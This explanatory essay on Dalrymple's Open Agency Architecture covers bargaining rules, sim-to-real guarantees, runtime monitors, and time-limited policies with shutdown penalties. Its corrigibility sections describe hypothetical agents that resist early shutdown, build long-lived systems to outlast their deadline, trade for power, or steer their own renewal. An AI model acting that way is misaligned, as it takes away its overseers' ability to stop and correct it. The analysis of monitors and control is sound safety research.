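- A simple majority threshold let through options that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of the 60 kidney cases.
- A rule that gave minorities only a proportional veto permitted options without majority support in all 60 kidney cases and all nine political ones.
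- The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake, as the mathematics guarantees. But in most of the cases where everyone accepted some option, it also permitted options that some people rejected. An extra step that compares options in pairs fixed this.

The experiments are useful mainly because they show that the other rules often fail on realistic data, not just in contrived examples. However, they assume that voters are honest. They also did not include votes on verified policies, so it is unclear how well the method would work when the options are neural networks that nobody can interpret. The method also does less than a bargaining solution, because it could permit both policy B and policy C and leave the town with the same conflict. It seems more suitable for deciding which outcomes the hard limits should forbid.

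*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which ARIA also supported, comes closer to the solver's task. Choo, Goldberg and Teh use only yes-or-no answers to look for a lottery that every stakeholder accepts. In one example, each of three options is unacceptable to at least one of three stakeholders, but all three stakeholders accept a lottery that gives the options chances of 25%, 60% and 15%.

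The basic algorithm proposes a lottery, which each stakeholder accepts or refuses. When someone refuses, the algorithm tests other mixtures with that person to find the exact boundary between the lotteries they accept and those they refuse. It then proposes a lottery that satisfies every boundary found so far, and continues until everyone agrees or no lottery is left. If the households insist on at least 4 and the operator on at least 5, any chance of policy B from 40% to 50% is acceptable to both. If the operator insists on 6, it needs at least a 60% chance, which is above the households' limit of 50%, and the algorithm proves that no agreement exists.

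The number of questions has to grow with the number of stakeholders, but the algorithm doesn't have to learn everyone's boundary. When there are far more stakeholders than options, a randomised version learns only a tiny fraction of the boundaries. By contrast, finding the lottery that the most people accept is computationally intractable in general. To handle disagreement, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) instead measures how far a lottery lies outside what each person accepts and minimises a combined total.

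Choo and colleagues' method does not require comparing people's utilities. But they say they deliberately set aside the problem of strategic answers, and an operator that knew the method could refuse everything below 6. The method also does not choose among several acceptable lotteries, as a bargaining rule would.

Another problem is that they apply each person's minimum standard to the average over the lottery. If the town applied its daily limit this way, a lottery with a 60% chance of policy A and a 40% chance of policy C would pass, with an average risk of 0.096%. The draw would then probably leave the hospital with policy A, whose daily risk is 0.15%. This cannot happen under Dalrymple's procedure, because the solver considers only policies that have already passed on their own.

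Dalrymple's call also included a planned second phase, worth £1 million, to evaluate how such systems affect society. Since changing direction in 2025, the programme has had two technical areas, tooling and applications. The sociotechnical call is now in its archive.

### A political bargain in place of alignment

Kolly and Segerie object that this part of the plan puts a "political bargain in place of outer alignment". Outer alignment means giving an AI system the right goal, whereas a bargain gives it whatever goal the negotiators agree on. Kolly and Segerie also expect the negotiations to be politically difficult. They hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that the search for objectionable trajectories would expose harmful wishes, but they are unsure how robust the result would be.

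The objection is right that a bargaining rule does not test whether the parties want good things. If both the households and the operator want to dump the battery's waste in the next town, a lottery between two ways of doing so can be Pareto-optimal and fair by either rule. Only a hard limit would protect the next town, and someone would have to ask for it.

But more conventional alignment methods have the same problem. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, notes that training on human feedback implicitly assumes that people share an intuition, which developers can recover by asking many evaluators. When the evaluators really disagree, training still combines their preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule deliberately. *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point about constitutions, the written principles that some developers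 use to train language models. Someone must decide who has a say in them, and the researchers who introduced the method wrote theirs in what they called a fairly ad hoc way. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) compares an AI system that ignores the people it affects to a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets their way. With an open bargain, people can at least see the weights and argue about them.

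Dalrymple also has practical reasons for favoring bargaining. He thinks powerful actors would be more willing to build a safer system together if they knew how they would share control of it and each preferred the arrangement to the status quo. The arrangement would also let people argue for regulation on grounds of fairness and public benefit as well as safety. He adds that groups could use simple early versions to help decide how to divide research money and computing power, which would give people experience with the method while mistakes would still do little harm.

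This case is persuasive for the parties to the bargain, but it can conflict with fairness to everyone else. A coalition needs the actors who could otherwise build dangerous AI, and they get more from the bargain because of that ability if the disagreement point is what would realistically happen without a deal. People in poor countries without AI laboratories have no comparable threat, so they would get little unless someone deliberately raised their weight. Nobody could opt out of a policy that ended the acute risk period for the whole world, whereas someone who dislikes the values of one company's chatbot can use another.

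Future people are in the weakest position, because they can neither report their wishes nor vote. A representative could speak for them, but nobody could check whether she was right, and each present party would want one who shared its own views. If votes were weighted by numbers, future people might outnumber the living so heavily that their representative would decide almost everything. Hard limits, for example on irreversible damage, seem a more sensible way to protect them than a share in the bargain. Present stakeholders would still write those limits, though, and would be the ones to lose out if the limits were strict.

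## Carrying the guarantee from the simulation to the real system

The certificate for policy B shows that its daily risk is at most 0.06% in the engineers' model. Once the town installs policy B, the policy trades from a real battery, and the proof applies only if the model accurately describes the battery, the town and the computer that runs the policy.

### Six ways the model can be wrong

- Wrong parameters. Surges come on 5% of days, for example, and the engineers allowed for at most 3%.
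- Missing variables. Nobody connected surges to hot weather, or thought of floods.
- Sensor error. The controller estimates the battery's charge from a voltage. If the estimate is five points too high, the battery is at 35% when the controller's input is 40%.
- Delays. In the model, "stop selling" takes effect at once. The real electronics may take several seconds, which is long enough to interrupt the hospital's supply.
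- Rounding. If the verified policy sells only at £50 or more, and the controller's chip rounds £49.9996 up to £50, the controller sells when it should hold.
- Software that does something else. A programmer installs last month's version of the network, or supplies kilowatts where it expects megawatts.

Engineers can do most about the last two, because people designed the computer and know its rules. As a stretch goal, Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposed software that would turn a neural network into a program that computes, with high assurance, exactly the function the verifier checked. Ammann's 2026 thesis raises a related problem for regulators and customers, who need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system they are getting.

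The other four depend on facts about the world. Engineers can model sensor errors and delays as ranges, but they have to get the ranges right.

### Training on randomised simulations

The easiest remedy is domain randomisation. The training program varies simulator settings such as the battery's capacity, the meter's error and the frequency of surges from run to run, so that the policy learns to cope with all the variations. This often helps, but it gives no guarantee, because a policy can have a high average score and still fail badly in a few conditions.

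In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) used randomised simulations to train policies to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a four-rotor drone to a given point. They used four versions of reinforcement learning on each task. Training converged for all the policies, but they were still unsafe in further simulations, where they broke the safety limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of cart scenarios and 5.3% to 47.6% of drone scenarios.

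Curcio and colleagues' own method alternates between training a policy and testing it on random scenarios. Any scenario the policy fails goes into the training set. The policy passes when about 460 new scenarios in a row produce no failure, which shows with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios.

This is a weaker claim than a certificate makes. It applies to scenarios drawn at random from the simulator, so a policy that fails in one particular heatwave could easily pass. It also requires the simulator to be accurate.

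### Proof over a credal set

A proof over a credal set gives a guarantee about the real system as long as the set contains the true probabilities. The real surge probability can change from day to day, provided that it stays between 1% and 3%. If it leaves that range, the proof guarantees nothing, although the risk may grow only gradually. The engineers therefore need a way to measure how wrong the model is.

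### Bounds based on measured error

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the error on the robot itself. They put the robot in a randomly chosen state, give it a randomly chosen command, and compare the state it reaches with the state the model predicts. They repeat this N times and call the largest difference Λ. They prove that, with confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the probability that the next random trial has an error larger than Λ is at most ε.

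If the chance of an error larger than Λ were more than ε, each trial would have less than a 1 − ε chance of staying within Λ, and N trials in a row would have less than a (1 − ε)ᴺ chance. With 299 trials, the engineers could be 95% confident that at most 1% of errors exceed the largest one they saw. Lowering that to 0.1% would take 2,995 trials.

Engineers can then add errors of up to Λ to the model and test or verify the controller against the modified model. A less accurate model has a larger Λ, so the controller has to tolerate larger errors.

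The theorem assumes that the trials are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the future resembles them. This is a strong assumption, because the controller's own commands may steer the machine into states that were rare in the trials. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) applied a similar method to a four-legged robot and found that the gap between simulator and robot differed enough between environments to tell them apart, so a bound measured on a laboratory floor may be wrong on grass.

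The bound also covers only one step of the model. If each step independently has a 1% chance of exceeding it, a run of 100 steps stays within it only 37% of the time. Akella and colleagues' model takes ten steps a second, so 100 steps last ten seconds. They also verify the controller in simulation using errors drawn evenly at random from within the bound. Real errors may all push the same way, as when a meter always reads too high, and a controller that copes with random errors may not cope with those.

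A single number large enough to cover the model's worst errors is also too cautious in conditions where the model is accurate. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) calculate a bound that varies with the state and the command. They compare a simple model with a detailed simulator at a grid of sample points, fit a function that lies above all the differences, and add one allowance for the space between the points and another for random noise. They assume that the noise has a limited variance and that a small change in the state causes only a proportionately small change in what happens next. A battery that disconnects itself below a certain voltage would violate the second assumption.

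A test of a controller from earlier work, which had assumed the simulator had no randomness, shows why the noise matters. The controller had to steer a small wheeled robot past obstacles, and 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point ended in a collision.

But their bound measures the difference between a model and a simulator, and they assume the simulator is close to reality. The same is true of an earlier version by Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, which represents the bound as a neural network. Akella and colleagues' bound is cruder, but it comes from real robots.

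### Monitoring with a backup controller

Another option is to check the policy's actions while it runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the traditional simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches an unverified controller and switches to a verified backup just before the system would become unsafe. But someone has to build and verify the backup.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. In their design neither controller has to be verified, because a decision module always keeps a plan that it has already checked. If the town's battery used this design, each half-hour would go like this:

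1. The trading policy proposes a command, such as "sell".
2. A backup planner extends it into a full plan: sell for this half-hour, buy until the hospital's reserve is full, then hold.
3. The decision module checks the plan against the model. The plan passes only if the hospital keeps its power throughout, and would keep it if the last command were repeated forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
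4. The battery carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module stores the rest.
5. The battery and the town move to their next state, and the cycle starts again.

The proof of safety is by induction. The module starts with a safe plan. If it has a safe plan at the beginning of some half-hour, it either keeps that plan or replaces it with another that has passed the check, so the command it carries out comes from a safe plan. The rest of that plan is still safe whatever state the battery ends up in, because the check covered every disturbance. The module therefore has a safe plan at the beginning of the next half-hour, and so of every later one.

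This argument does not depend on how good the trading policy and the backup planner are. If they are very bad, though, the battery will spend most of its time holding. A module that rejected every plan would be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the module never overrides the trading policy if both controllers and the module are good enough.

The design was tested on simulated F-16 fighters with neural networks as controllers. In one scenario, 15 aircraft had to cross a circle. Two of them collided when the networks flew alone, but with the decision module the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and ended up flying something like a roundabout.

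Many systems have no state as safe as "hold". A car can pull over and a drone can land, but the F-16s had to keep flying, so they needed a backup plan they could follow indefinitely. For an AI system that is supposed to prevent catastrophes caused by others, stopping might be dangerous.

The design also can't rule out every risk if the disturbances include rare ones that no plan survives. Dalrymple's version requires only that the backup be "very likely" to keep the system safe after each action. The induction still works, but the small risks add up. If each half-hourly check allowed a risk of one in 100,000, the total over 30 days could reach 1.4%, above the town's 1% limit for a whole deployment.

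The decision module checks plans against a model. Mehmood and colleagues assume that the model is accurate and that the module receives the true state of the system. The town's protection against a bad policy depends on both assumptions. If the meter reads too high, or a surge is larger than any in the model, the module can approve a plan that leaves the hospital without power.

Dalrymple proposed catching a bad model by monitoring the sensor readings and estimates that the proof depends on. Ammann describes automated systems in which the certificate would cover the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

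### What happened on real machines

Hardware tests have so far been small. Curcio and colleagues compared three controllers on a real cart and a real drone. Two were neural policies that had passed their statistical test, one of them trained with added noise. The third was a simple linear controller with a mathematical certificate, which engineers had derived from a linear model that left out wind and other disturbances.

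Each run on the cart lasted 20 seconds and began from one of three positions, with or without a powerful fan blowing. The policy trained with noise generally settled fastest. From the furthest position with the fan on, it settled in just over a second. The linear controller took more than two seconds, and the other neural policy had not settled by the end of the run.

The drone had to fly between set points in a cage 4 metres square and 2.5 metres high. The team first flew each of the three controllers three times in Gazebo, a detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to match the real machine. They did about equally well. On the real drone, the linear controller was slower than the others even in still air, and it failed with the fan on. Both neural policies completed the course. The one trained with noise followed it most closely but was slower than the other.

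The controller with the mathematical certificate was the one that failed, and a good simulator had not predicted the failure. The certificate was correct for the linear model. Curcio and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between that model and the drone, which the fan made worse. A proof that allowed for a range of winds would have been a fairer test of what Dalrymple proposes.

Akella and colleagues tested their method on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech with small wheeled robots. They modelled both kinds of robot as a unicycle, a point that can only move forwards and turn. This is a crude model of a four-legged robot, but the measured error bound accounted for the difference between the two. They designed and verified the controllers entirely in simulation, then ran them on the robots without tuning. In a variety of randomised tests,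 the controllers steered the robots to their goals past obstacles and, in the Robotarium, past other moving robots.

These results show that a guarantee can still hold on a real machine when the machine is small, its physics is familiar, and people can measure the model's error. But they can't confirm that failures are as rare as a safety limit requires. Sixty runs in a row without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that a controller fails less than about 5% of the time, while the town's limit for a single day is 0.1%.

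### How long it would take to notice

Suppose surges actually come on 5% of days. Policy B's daily risk is then 0.1% instead of the proven 0.06%, which equals the town's daily limit. The engineers want the monitor to detect this.

The monitor could count surges and sound an alarm if there are too many. Over 100 days, the engineers should expect three surges at the highest rate the proof allows (3% of days) and five at the true rate. Those numbers are so close that, because of chance, the count often won't show which rate is the real one. The table shows how several alarms would perform.

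| The alarm sounds at | Chance of an alarm if surges come on 5% of days | Chance of a false alarm if they come on 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more surges in 100 days | 56% | 18% |
| 6 or more in 100 days | 38% | 8% |
| 8 or more in 100 days | 13% | 1% |
| 40 or more in 1,000 days | 94% | 4% |

An alarm triggered by six surges would therefore miss the error more often than not. If the count restarted every 100 days, detecting the error would take about 260 days on average. To be fairly sure of catching it without many false alarms, the engineers would have to count surges for nearly three years.

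Counting outages would be far worse. Over 100 days, policy B has about a 10% chance of causing at least one outage if surges come on 5% of days, and about a 6% chance if they come on 3%. The hospital would probably see no outage in either case. If it did see one, the harm the monitor was supposed to prevent would already have happened.

For rare harms, it is therefore better to monitor a more frequent event that leads to the harm. But this checks only part of the guarantee, which also relies on the claim that Policy B fails in only 2% of surges. To confirm with 95% confidence that the true figure is no higher, the engineers would need to see 149 surges in a row without an outage, which would take almost 14 years if surges come on 3% of days. They could speed this up with drills, imitating a surge while the hospital has a spare generator running, but a drill covers only the kinds of surge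 that someone thought to imitate.

Large errors are quicker to catch. In the faulty heatwave patch, the model predicted surges on at most 3% of hot days, when the true figure was 20%. An alarm that went off at two surges in a hot week would have a 42% chance of catching this error in the first hot week and a 67% chance within two, with false alarms in fewer than 2% of hot weeks. But the alarm would work only if the monitor counted hot days separately, so someone would already have to suspect that heat mattered.

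The right sensitivity for the alarm depends on what it triggers. If it only stops trading for a few days while engineers look at the data, the town loses a little income and can tolerate many false alarms. If shutting down is expensive or dangerous, people will want fewer false alarms, so they will make the alarm less sensitive and miss more real errors.

### Does a strong optimiser find the model's mistakes?

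Soares worries about adversarial pressure, and davidad replies that the planner can't target the model's errors because it learns only from the model. This leaves open how much harm a planner could do without targeting those errors.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value favours policies that the model overrates. Suppose that all the candidate policies would earn the same, but the model's estimates of their daily income have random errors with a standard deviation of £10. The policy with the highest estimate out of ten will look about £15 a day better than it is. Out of 1,000 it will look £32 better, and out of a million, £49. When errors are small and independent, as here, searching far more policies makes the overestimate only a few times larger. A variable missing from the model is more dangerous, because it can make a whole class of policies look much better than they are.

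Hard limits have a different problem, which is that a strong optimiser uses up whatever margin they leave, so even a small error in the wrong direction breaks them. More trading earns more money, so a planner that could adjust its policy freely would trade right up to the limit. In the town, it would choose a policy that fails in about 3.3% of surges, which gives a daily risk of exactly 0.1% if surges come on 3% of days. If they came on 5% of days, the risk would be 0.17%. Policy B stays within the limit at 5% only because the planner happened to offer nothing between policies A and B.

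Curcio and colleagues' drone experiments give mixed evidence on whether the guarantee carries over. Their method starts with a small range of starting conditions and widens it in stages. Two policies from the first stage had passed the statistical test for the small range, but neither could finish the course in the Gazebo simulator. The one trained with noise followed the course more accurately at first, then manoeuvred so aggressively that it crashed. It seems to have learned to rely on details of the simulator it was trained in.

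However, the policies from the final stage had been through much more optimisation and flew the real drone well, while the linear controller, which involved hardly any search, failed in the wind. The final range was 224 times as large as the one the linear controller's certificate covered, but because the drone's state has 12 dimensions, it was only about 57% wider in each dimension on average.

Stronger optimisation therefore isn't harmful in itself. It helped here because the extra training used harder conditions, and it would probably have hurt if the drone had only been trained to score higher under the original ones. But results from a small drone are weak evidence about a planner much more capable than the people who check its world model, since such a planner would search many more strategies that nobody has tried.

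The town can get some protection by requiring a proof over a wider range of surge probabilities than the engineers estimate. If policies had to meet the daily limit for every probability from 1% to 5%, the planner could offer nothing riskier than policy B. The town would then stay within its limit even if surges were more common than the engineers estimated, up to 5%. But it would give up the income from any riskier policy that the narrower range would have allowed.

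## Setting an end date and deriving the next policy

A wider safety margin makes a bad surprise less likely on any one day, but if a policy runs indefinitely, the daily risks add up and the town changes. Dalrymple's procedure therefore gives each policy an end date, after which people have to derive and approve a successor. This depends on the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, his claim that people can train capable agents under time limits and so avoid lock-in.

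### Making a policy stop

The simplest time limit is a finite horizon, where the training program counts only the rewards a policy earns before a fixed date. If the town sets the horizon at 16 days, the controller gains nothing by preparing for day 17, but it also gains nothing by stopping. Charge left in the battery would earn it no reward, so it would sell all it could on the last evening. If a surge came the next day, before the battery had recharged, the hospital would lose power. The chance of a surge that day could be 3%, three times the risk the town allows for a whole deployment.

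In December 2022, Dalrymple described a reward that also gives the agent a reason to stop. When the time runs out, the agent gets 0 if it has shut down. Otherwise it pays a penalty:

penalty = C × number of steps × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step)

C can be any number greater than 1. Dalrymple proves that if some policy is certain to shut down in time, then the best policy shuts down in time with probability at least 1 − 1/C.

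Suppose the controller can earn between £0 and £100 a day for 16 days, and C is 100. The penalty is then £160,000. A policy with a 2% chance of still running after the deadline would lose £3,200 on average in penalties and earn at most £1,600 over the whole term, so shutting down on the first morning and earning nothing would be better. The best policy must therefore have at most a 1% chance of overrunning, and probably a much smaller one, since it gains nothing by overrunning.

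Existing learning algorithms need only a small change, which is to take the time as an input:

value of an action at time t = reward at time t + expected value of the best action at time t + 1

The value after the last step is 0, and the program works backwards from there, so the penalty also affects earlier decisions. If shutting down takes an hour, for example, the controller begins an hour before the deadline.

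Kolly and Segerie specify that the agent must also transition gracefully to its shutdown state. For the battery, this might be a state in which the hospital's reserve is full, every sale is settled and the electronics are set to "hold". The penalty would then apply to a controller that stopped on time but left the battery empty.

The town could also demand a proof of the handover. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple expected a typical guarantee to give a range for the probability that a condition holds at a later time, provided that another condition holds at the start. Here the later condition would be the safe state at the end of day 16. Such a proof would be useful because his theorem about the penalty covers only the best possible policy. Training finds approximate ones, and he warns that these may pursue longer-term goals in situations unlike those in training. The proof would apply to the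 network that the town installs, though only within the world model.

### A timer instead of a button

Almost any goal gives an AI agent a reason to keep people away from its shutdown button, because it can't earn rewards once it is switched off. If its designers compensate by rewarding it for shutting down, it may have a reason to get the button pressed. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a design with neither incentive and, by Dalrymple's account, gave up.

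A timer avoids this dilemma because the deadline arrives whatever the agent does. The best policy also gains nothing by tampering with its clock, since a slow clock would make it overrun and incur the penalty. Kolly and Segerie conclude that the thesis lets people bypass the corrigibility problem "quite simply".

Dalrymple accepted a commenter's point that his timer is hardly corrigibility, because operators have no input between deployment and the deadline. Until then, the agent still has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. His example is a robot that folds laundry for ten minutes. Taking over the world would need at least a day, so the robot has no reason to begin. But if it could make itself safe from interference in two minutes, it would lose only a fifth of its working time, which would be worthwhile if it otherwise faced more than a 20% chance of an early shutdown.

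*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes corrigibility as a safety net that lets developers test and improve AI systems in dangerous settings, knowing the systems aren't looking for ways to subvert them. It also argues that corrigibility becomes harder to train as systems get smarter. A timer provides part of the safety net by letting people make changes between terms. But if the town's engineers find a serious mistake on day 3, they need another way to stop the controller, such as a switch it can't affect. Training an agent to have no preference about how long it runs might also help.

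In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple says the timer lets stakeholders change course only if the specification keeps most humans "physically and mentally intact". He also expects the timer to limit power-seeking, because any power the agent gained would have to be useful before the deadline.

The commenter who raised the point about corrigibility also worried that an agent unsure whether it had really shut down might build something to outlast it and complete the shutdown. Dalrymple replied that this would rarely be worthwhile unless the penalty were extremely large. Suppose the shutdown mechanism fails once in 10,000 times. If C is 100, the expected penalty is 1% of the most the agent could earn, so it has little to gain from extra insurance. If C is 10,000, the expected penalty equals everything it could earn. A larger penalty gives a stronger guarantee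 that the agent will stop, but also a stronger reason for it to take drastic steps to ensure that it does. The commenter was not fully satisfied, because an agent that has finished its task early might use the remaining time to pursue even a tiny gain.

There is little experimental evidence on this. Developers routinely train agents in episodes of fixed length, but this doesn't show that a highly capable agent would stop on time, leave its surroundings in order and refrain from influencing what follows. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie listed experiments on the thesis as future work, and no published test of it on a capable agent seems to have appeared since.

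### Decades, a week or a minute

Dalrymple wanted time limits at more than one level, and the suggested lengths differ enormously:

| What runs | Suggested term | Who decides what runs next | What the limit mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level policy, in the 2022 post | Some number of decades | Stakeholders | Permanent lock-in |
| High-level policy, in the 2023 explanation | About a week | Human operators | Mistakes that people notice only after deployment |
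| Narrow agents, in the 2023 explanation | About a minute | The high-level policy | Long-range plans by agents that act directly on the world |

In an online exchange about his timer, Dalrymple gave the top-level policy a term of days, much closer to the week than to his earlier figure of decades. Under the town's 1% limit, a 20-year deployment would need a daily risk below about one in 730,000. That is over 400 times lower than policy B's proven bound and over 100 times lower than policy C's.

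A term of decades would leave time for alignment research and spare the coalition from renegotiating everything each week. But if the policy proved unsuitable, people would have to live with it for much of their lives. In a later comment, davidad calls time limits a "fail-safe" against lock-in. His main protection against this would be an objective that penalises an AI system for narrowing the future more than its goal requires. For example, weeks when the hospital keeps its power normally differ in other ways, such as when people cook or charge their cars. A controller that protected the hospital by forcing everyone onto one fixed schedule would remove this variety and score badly.

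A week-long term lets people restart everything if they dislike the result. Kolly and Segerie say that operators could delete the high-level policy and repeat the earlier steps, but that this would help with malfunctions rather than misalignment. This distinction is sensible because a misaligned policy might do irreversible damage within the week.

A week contains 10,080 minutes, so people could not approve each narrow agent's successor, and the high-level policy would decide instead. The narrow agents would train in simulators that cover a small part of the world model in more detail. Each might write some code or make one movement with a robotic arm. Kolly and Segerie would ideally limit them in other ways, for instance by confining each to one place and one level of abstraction, or by requiring several policies to agree before acting, as redundant aircraft computers do. Without such limits,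 an agent could send a message or copy a file within a minute, with effects that last for years.

### How long the battery policies may run

The town allows a 1% risk of an outage over a whole deployment. Policy B's proven daily risk is 0.06%, so it may run for 16 days, and a 17th would take the total above the limit. Policy C's daily risk is 0.015%, which allows 66 days. These terms change if the engineers learn more about surges:

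| Daily chance of a surge | Longest term for policy B | Longest term for policy C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 25 days | 100 days |
| 1% to 3% | 16 days | 66 days |
| 1% to 5% | 10 days | 40 days |

Suppose the town keeps the original range and renews policy B all year. Each of the 23 terms meets the limit, but the proven bound still allows a risk of about 20% for the whole year, the same as for a single 365-day deployment, because stopping a policy and immediately restarting it doesn't make the hospital any safer. For policy C, the figure is about 5%.

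Shorter terms could even increase the risk permitted over a year. With one-week terms, a policy could carry the maximum daily risk of 0.1% every day without reaching the term limit of 1%. The two limits would then permit a risk of nearly a third over a year, compared with about a fifth for 16-day terms. The town therefore also needs an annual limit. A limit of 5% would allow policy B on about 85 days of the year, or policy C on about 340.

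Expiry helps if each renewal uses new knowledge, or if people can decline to renew. Suppose that at the start of the year, new heat pumps raise the daily chance of a surge to 5%. If policy B ran all year, the risk of at least one outage would be about 31%. If the engineers learned about the heat pumps at the review after the fourth term and switched to policy C, the risk would be about 13%.

They would probably have to learn this from an installer or the power company, because 16 days of records contain very little evidence about surges. Even if surges happen on 5% of days, there is a 44% chance that a term will have none. An end date gives people a regular occasion to reconsider the policy, but someone still has to collect information that could lead them to change it.

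### Deriving a successor

The next policy goes through the same procedure as the one it replaces:

1. The modellers update the world model. They add the latest records and anything else that has changed, such as the heat pumps or wear on the battery.
2. Stakeholders revise their desiderata. The hospital may have opened a new ward, or the households may have found that the cooling fan bothers them more than they expected.
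3. The planner searches the updated model. It can reuse the old policy as a starting point, but it should also look for alternatives.
4. The verifier produces a new certificate, even if the policy hasn't changed. The old certificate covered a particular starting state, surge range and number of days.
5. The bargaining solver compares the policies that pass. Prices may have changed what each policy is worth to the operator and the households.
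6. Stakeholders review the proposal and vote. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis includes methods for groups to make a "go/no-go" decision about every new deployment.
7. The old policy enters its safe state, and the new one takes over from there.

If preparing the next policy takes ten days, people have to begin on day 6 of a 16-day term, with little more than a third of the term's evidence. They could hold a quick final review on day 15, but they could not redo the whole procedure if something surprising happened on day 14. A longer term would give them more time to learn and prepare, but it would also keep a bad policy in place for longer.

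If the successor isn't ready, the current policy should stop by default. In the town, this costs some income but is safe, since the hospital never loses power when no controller is running. The town could not give policy B even one extra day under the 1% limit. If it had chosen ten-day terms, the risk would have reached only 0.6%, leaving room for a six-day extension. A term somewhat shorter than the maximum therefore gives people time to deal with delays.

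Another option is to keep a more cautious policy ready. In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, a backup policy takes over when a high-performance policy fails verification. The backup has stronger safety guarantees in a wider range of situations but does the task less well. The town could prepare policy C as a backup, as long as its certificate covers the state in which policy B leaves the battery. The town would also have to count the added days towards the annual limit, so that no one could reset the counted risk to zero by calling an extension a new deployment.

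### Effects that outlast the term

An agent with a short horizon can still do lasting damage. One commenter on Dalrymple's timer imagined an agent that finishes a skyscraper on time but builds it so badly that it collapses soon afterwards, in a way nobody could detect beforehand. The agent would neither gain nor lose anything from the collapse.

Stakeholders can reduce this problem by making the specification cover a longer period than the policy runs. For the battery, they could require that the controller's actions cause no outage in the month after the policy ends, so the planner would have to avoid draining the battery on the last evening. For a building, the period might need to be a century, and the world model would have to be accurate for that long. A strict requirement about the distant future may also lead the planner to control that future in advance, for example by leaving equipment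 behind.

Slow damage can escape notice because each term starts from the condition in which the last one ended. If trading reduces the battery's capacity by 0.8% in each 16-day term, nobody may object to any single renewal, but the battery will lose about 17% over a year. Reviewers should therefore compare the battery's current condition with its condition before the first deployment as well as at the last renewal.

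### Policies that influence their successors

A policy can also change people's values, which then shape the limits and wishes for the next policy. A commenter under *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* thought that a time limit makes a plan less likely to aim at changing people's values, but that some influence is inevitable. For example, if the operator spends a year paying households generous bonuses, the households may become less willing to ask for a quieter battery.

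Training could make this influence deliberate. If the training program runs a chain of policies and adjusts early ones according to how well later ones score, an early policy would learn to help its successors score well. The chain would then behave like one agent with a long horizon. Dalrymple accepted a proposal to let agents pause while people decide whether to continue, but only if the training signal doesn't pass back across the pause. In the town, the training program would have to score each policy only on its own 16 days and ignore whether anyone renewed it.

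Reviewers still select among policies when they decide which to renew. If they remember the last few days best, they will tend to renew policies that happen to be quiet at the end of a term, even if those policies take more risks earlier. After many renewals, the surviving policies could be good at getting renewed, although none was trained for it. Reviewers could guard against this by examining days chosen at random from the whole term.

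One commenter suggested that the laundry robot might create a long-lived AI system to gather resources, and promise those resources to anyone who helps with the folding now. Dalrymple agreed that his timer does not prevent such a trade. Another commenter added that a series of short-lived agents could trade with each other in a way that amounts to long-term power-seeking. The OAA specification would have to forbid these actions, which is possible only if the world model includes the other agents and the deals they might make.

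### When renewal becomes automatic

Renewal can become a formality without anyone intending it, because approving the old policy takes one vote, while replacing it takes a new search, a new proof and probably some debate. Reviewers may also stop reading the reports after ten uneventful terms.

The bargaining rules can have the same effect. Suppose the town chose its first policy by lottery and drew policy B, worth 2 to the households and 8 to the operator. If policy B continues whenever talks fail, the operator has no reason to accept anything else, because 8 is the most it can get. Policy B then becomes permanent, although the households agreed only to a lottery. If the battery instead stands idle whenever talks fail, both parties have a reason to negotiate again. A policy therefore needs to end unless people actively approve another.

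Dependence makes it harder to let a policy end. Once the hospital relied on the controller in every surge, stopping would carry a daily risk of up to 3%, or 50 times policy B's proven bound. Even if the reviewers suspected that policy B's true risk was 20 times that bound, their only reasonable vote would be to renew it for now.

The town could run without the controller for one day in every term to check that the hospital can still manage alone. That would cost about 6% of the trading income. This kind of test is much harder to arrange for a policy that guards against attacks or rogue AI systems, because the catastrophe the policy is supposed to prevent might happen during a single unprotected day.

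## Using verified, time-limited AI to end the acute risk period

Dalrymple designed OAA to produce an AI system that would protect people from other AI systems until people learned to build ones that need no proof of safety. He says in *A list of core AI safety problems* that this would let them experiment with less risk in the meantime.

He did not want people to defer to this system for ever. Preventing disasters would not by itself bring about most of what a good future could contain.

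### A test for the strategy

In the essay that led to the 2022 post, Dalrymple says any strategy of this kind should be a strong Pareto improvement over what would otherwise happen, for a coalition large enough to carry it out. Such a coalition is roughly a weighted majority of the strategically important AI decision-makers. He judges each member's gain by its actual preferences, as they would be if it were well informed.

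The test therefore depends on what laboratories and governments want, whether or not they should want it. For a strategy to pass, an executive who cares mostly about profit must expect it to bring more profit, or at least a better chance of surviving to spend it. Dalrymple was optimistic that such people would agree to a strategy that passed the test, and thought any other strategy would need unrealistic political victories.

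### What the system would do

The 2022 post does not specify how the system would end the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie leave the choice to the stakeholders and give two examples, nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot. These would need completely different world models and specifications, so without that choice the procedure lacked its most important input.

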